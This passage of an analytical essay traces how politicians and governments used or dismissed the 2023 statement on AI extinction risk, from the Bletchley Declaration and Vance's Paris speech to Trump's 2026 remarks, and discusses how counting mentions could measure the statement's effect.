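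The two leaders also used the sentence to introduce different policies. Von der Leyen urged the Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The signers had endorsed neither policy. The two leaders did seem to share one idea, an international panel of experts modelled on the one that assesses climate science.

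### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not mention extinction or quote the Center's sentence.

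| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Own words for the worst danger | Use of the May 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Sunak and three company heads | "existential threats" | Not yet published |
| 30 May | Jean-Pierre | "risk" | Answered a question about it |
| 30 May | Sunak | reports of "an existential risk" | Shared it |
| 31 May | Kirby | "peril" | Answered a question about it |
| June | Sunak | risks "some would call existential" | None |
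| 13 September | Von der Leyen | "very real threats" | Quoted it in full |
| 26 October | Sunak | humanity "could lose control of AI completely" | Quoted it in full |
| 1–2 November | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |

The Bletchley declaration used milder wording than Sunak had a week before, as would be expected of a text that so many governments had to accept. Its phrase "issues of control" could mean anything from human extinction to a chatbot that ignores its instructions. The declaration also covered fairness, privacy, disinformation and the benefits of AI, so a government could sign it for many reasons.

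Even so, the declaration gave governments common knowledge that they had all accepted a warning of catastrophic harm, which the Center's list could not do. An American official could now raise the subject with a Chinese one by pointing to a text both governments had accepted, although the text revealed little about how worried either government was.

### Paris and the withdrawal of permission

The third summit in the series took place in Paris in February 2025. The hosts dropped "Safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. According to Reuters, JD Vance, who had been American vice-president for three weeks, said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He also told the leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the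 R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, praised him for rejecting a risk-averse approach.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration at the end of the summit. Later that week the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The example of the hesitant researcher can be adapted to show how a new leader might silence officials. Suppose an official worries about losing control of AI, and being honest about it is worth 3 to her. Under a leader who has raised the subject himself, the penalty for speaking is 4 minus the number of other officials already speaking, so she will speak if one other does. A new leader who ridicules the subject raises the starting penalty to 14, so she now needs eleven others. If six such officials have been speaking, each sees only five others, and all six fall silent. If twelve have been speaking,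 each sees eleven others, and they can all continue.

In the example, one person at the top changes how risky it is to speak, though nobody changes her mind about AI. Whether officials keep talking depends on how many had joined in before the change. Researchers are less exposed to this, because no one can withdraw Hinton's signature and their field has no leader who can make it embarrassing to agree with him. Employees of one company are more like officials. If permission to speak can be withdrawn, a statement meant to encourage officials has to work quickly or get enough of them talking that they continue after an election.

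But the retreat of 2025 happened mainly because the people in office had changed. Jean-Pierre and Kirby had left with Biden, Sunak had lost an election in 2024, and Vance was new and may have believed everything he said. Finding officials who had lost permission to speak would mean following those who kept their jobs. Good people to start with would be von der Leyen, who was still president of the Commission, and civil servants who had worked on AI under both Biden and Trump.

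Governments also seem to find it harder to abolish an organisation than to take back a statement. Sunak announced the British institute in the speech in which he quoted the sentence about extinction. His successors renamed it, but it kept its staff and went on testing models. If the sentence helped him justify setting up the institute, that may have been a more lasting effect than anything he said.

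### Legislators put their names down

Legislators can speak more freely than ministers because their words do not commit a government. In Britain the campaign group ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, and more than 100 had done so by December 2025. ControlAI's text cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The legislators themselves claim that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security.

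The legislators used the same technique as Sunak and von der Leyen, with two differences. They signed as individuals, so a hesitant colleague could look for members of her own party on the list. They also asked their government to pass a law, which the signers of May 2023 had avoided. The legislators were now using the Center's sentence to support their own request, though people who disagreed about what should follow from it could still quote it. Like any list of names, theirs does not show what Parliament as a whole thinks.

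In the United States, legislators more often put their names to bills. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control. In the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored a broader AI bill in 2026. Transformer covered it under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

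Politicians who warn about AI are harder to dismiss as partisan when they sponsor a bill with someone from the other party. A Republican acting alone may look like an enemy of business, and a Democrat acting alone may look like an enemy of a Republican president. A cosponsor from the other party can therefore help a politician more than hundreds of scientists who all seem to come from one political side. But a bill contains many provisions, and someone can sponsor it to prevent fraud or keep ahead of China without fearing that AI will escape human control.

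### President Trump answers the warnings

By 2026 the American government was no longer ignoring the subject. According to Transformer, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models and getting early access to them. His public remarks were much less cautious than the order.

On 13 September, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The following week he scoffed at "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'" and said robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

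Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence". He promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it. By 9 October he was describing anyone who said "artificial intelligence" as the enemy. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, pointed out that Trump's order bound only federal agencies and that the courts limit how much pressure a president can put on the press and companies.

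Trump kept to the same position in November. Three days after the midterm elections, he praised the "riches" that AI would bring, according to Porter's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (2026). On 9 November he called the risks of AI exaggerated and controllable, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026). Cash (2026) noted in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* that he had also taken to saying "superior intelligence", and worried about his claim to be its indispensable guardian.

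Officials were talking about the subject again, but without the concern they had shown in 2023. In Paris, Vance needed only a sentence to dismiss safety. In the autumn of 2026, Trump dismissed the warnings at least three times in two months, which he had no reason to do unless he thought many people had heard them. A president who denies a danger helps make it common knowledge that others fear it, but he also makes it more awkward for members of his party and staff of his agencies to share that fear.

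The new name could also cause confusion. The organisers of the October 2025 statement used "superintelligence" only for machines that surpass all humans. If official documents apply the word to the chatbots people already use, a senator who says nobody should build superintelligence will seem to be against all AI.

### What a count of mentions could show

One way to test whether the Center achieved its aim is to count how often politicians and newspapers mentioned extinction from AI before and after 30 May 2023. Stanford University's AI Index counted mentions of AI for any reason, including jobs and schools, in legislative proceedings around the world. It found 1,247 in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, an increase of 74 percent. These annual totals cannot separate the effect of the statement in May from that of GPT-4's release in March.

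Even a monthly count of the word "extinction" could mislead, because it could rise just because legislators were talking more about AI in general. Suppose they mentioned AI 1,000 times in the six months before the statement and 3,000 times in the six months after, while their mentions of extinction rose from 20 to 60. Mentions of extinction would have tripled but stayed at 2 percent of AI mentions.

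The speeches and briefings described above show other ways to go wrong:

- A search of the two White House briefings of May 2023 would find the word "extinction", but only reporters said it.
- The same search would miss Doocy's question in March, because he quoted an expert who wrote about everyone dying.
- The transcript of Vance's Paris speech in *Remarks* (2025) comes with an automatic list of its subjects, which includes "safety" as well as "dinner". He had brought up safety to say that he would not discuss it.
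- Trump's order will increase the number of times "super intelligence" appears in federal documents, even if nobody in the government has become more worried.

A better count would record who was speaking and whether they asserted the danger, reported what others thought, or denied it. In the 2023 table, the remarks closest to an assertion that humanity is at risk are Sunak's joint statement in May and his speech in October. An increase in officials reporting other people's warnings would fit the Center's aim of opening up discussion, but an increase in officials asserting the danger themselves would be stronger evidence that they felt safe to say what they thought. Some might still be exaggerating to please worried voters.

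The counts would also have to start well before the statement. If mentions had already been rising by 20 percent a month since ChatGPT came out, another 20 percent rise in June would not be evidence that the statement had any effect. A sudden jump followed by a fall would not show that officials had become freer to speak either, since reporters ask about whatever is in the news that week.

### What else might have moved officials

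The strongest rival explanation for what officials said in 2023 is that they were responding to the company heads. Jean-Pierre and Kirby both answered questions about the statement by mentioning the administration's recent meeting with chief executives. Sunak told the Royal Society that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were warning of the risks. He announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, so his officials had probably been planning it before the statement came out.

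The same executives signed the statement, so it is impossible to separate the effect of their private lobbying from that of their public signatures. But Sunak could quote the statement to justify a policy, because it was public and hundreds of people had signed it, most of whom did not run AI companies. He could not have done that with what three businessmen told him in Downing Street.

Contact with company heads has not always had the same effect. A photograph in Cash's article shows Trump meeting technology executives on 29 September 2026, but he was still dismissing the risks in November. By then the companies were sending mixed messages, so leaders could choose which of them to listen to. Transformer reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", while many executives wanted fewer rules.

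New models alone do not seem to have changed what officials said. About two weeks after the release of GPT-4, people in the briefing room laughed at Doocy's question and Britain published its light-touch plan. Governments take months to write such plans, so the models may have influenced officials only after a delay. The models also alarmed the experts, so they are a cause of the statement as well as a competing explanation for any change in what officials said.

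In 2026, warnings from inside the companies and alarming incidents mattered more than a three-year-old list of signatures. CNA linked the heated American debate to two Anthropic researchers who had warned of extinction, and Trump made his remark about negative forces within days of Coxon's resignation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark introduced the July letter from AI company employees with the words "After the warning shots come the pleas". Officials would probably have had to respond to these events even if nobody had signed anything in 2023.

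A congressman can lose his job when voters dislike his opinion, which is not true of a researcher. Porter described growing grassroots opposition to AI in November 2026, and much of the anger was about data centres. A politician can satisfy people who object to a data centre without discussing extinction, and Trump responded to the opposition by praising the technology. Voters who feared extinction would give officials a stronger reason to speak than any list of experts could, but it would be even harder to know what the officials privately believed, because they would be following the voters.
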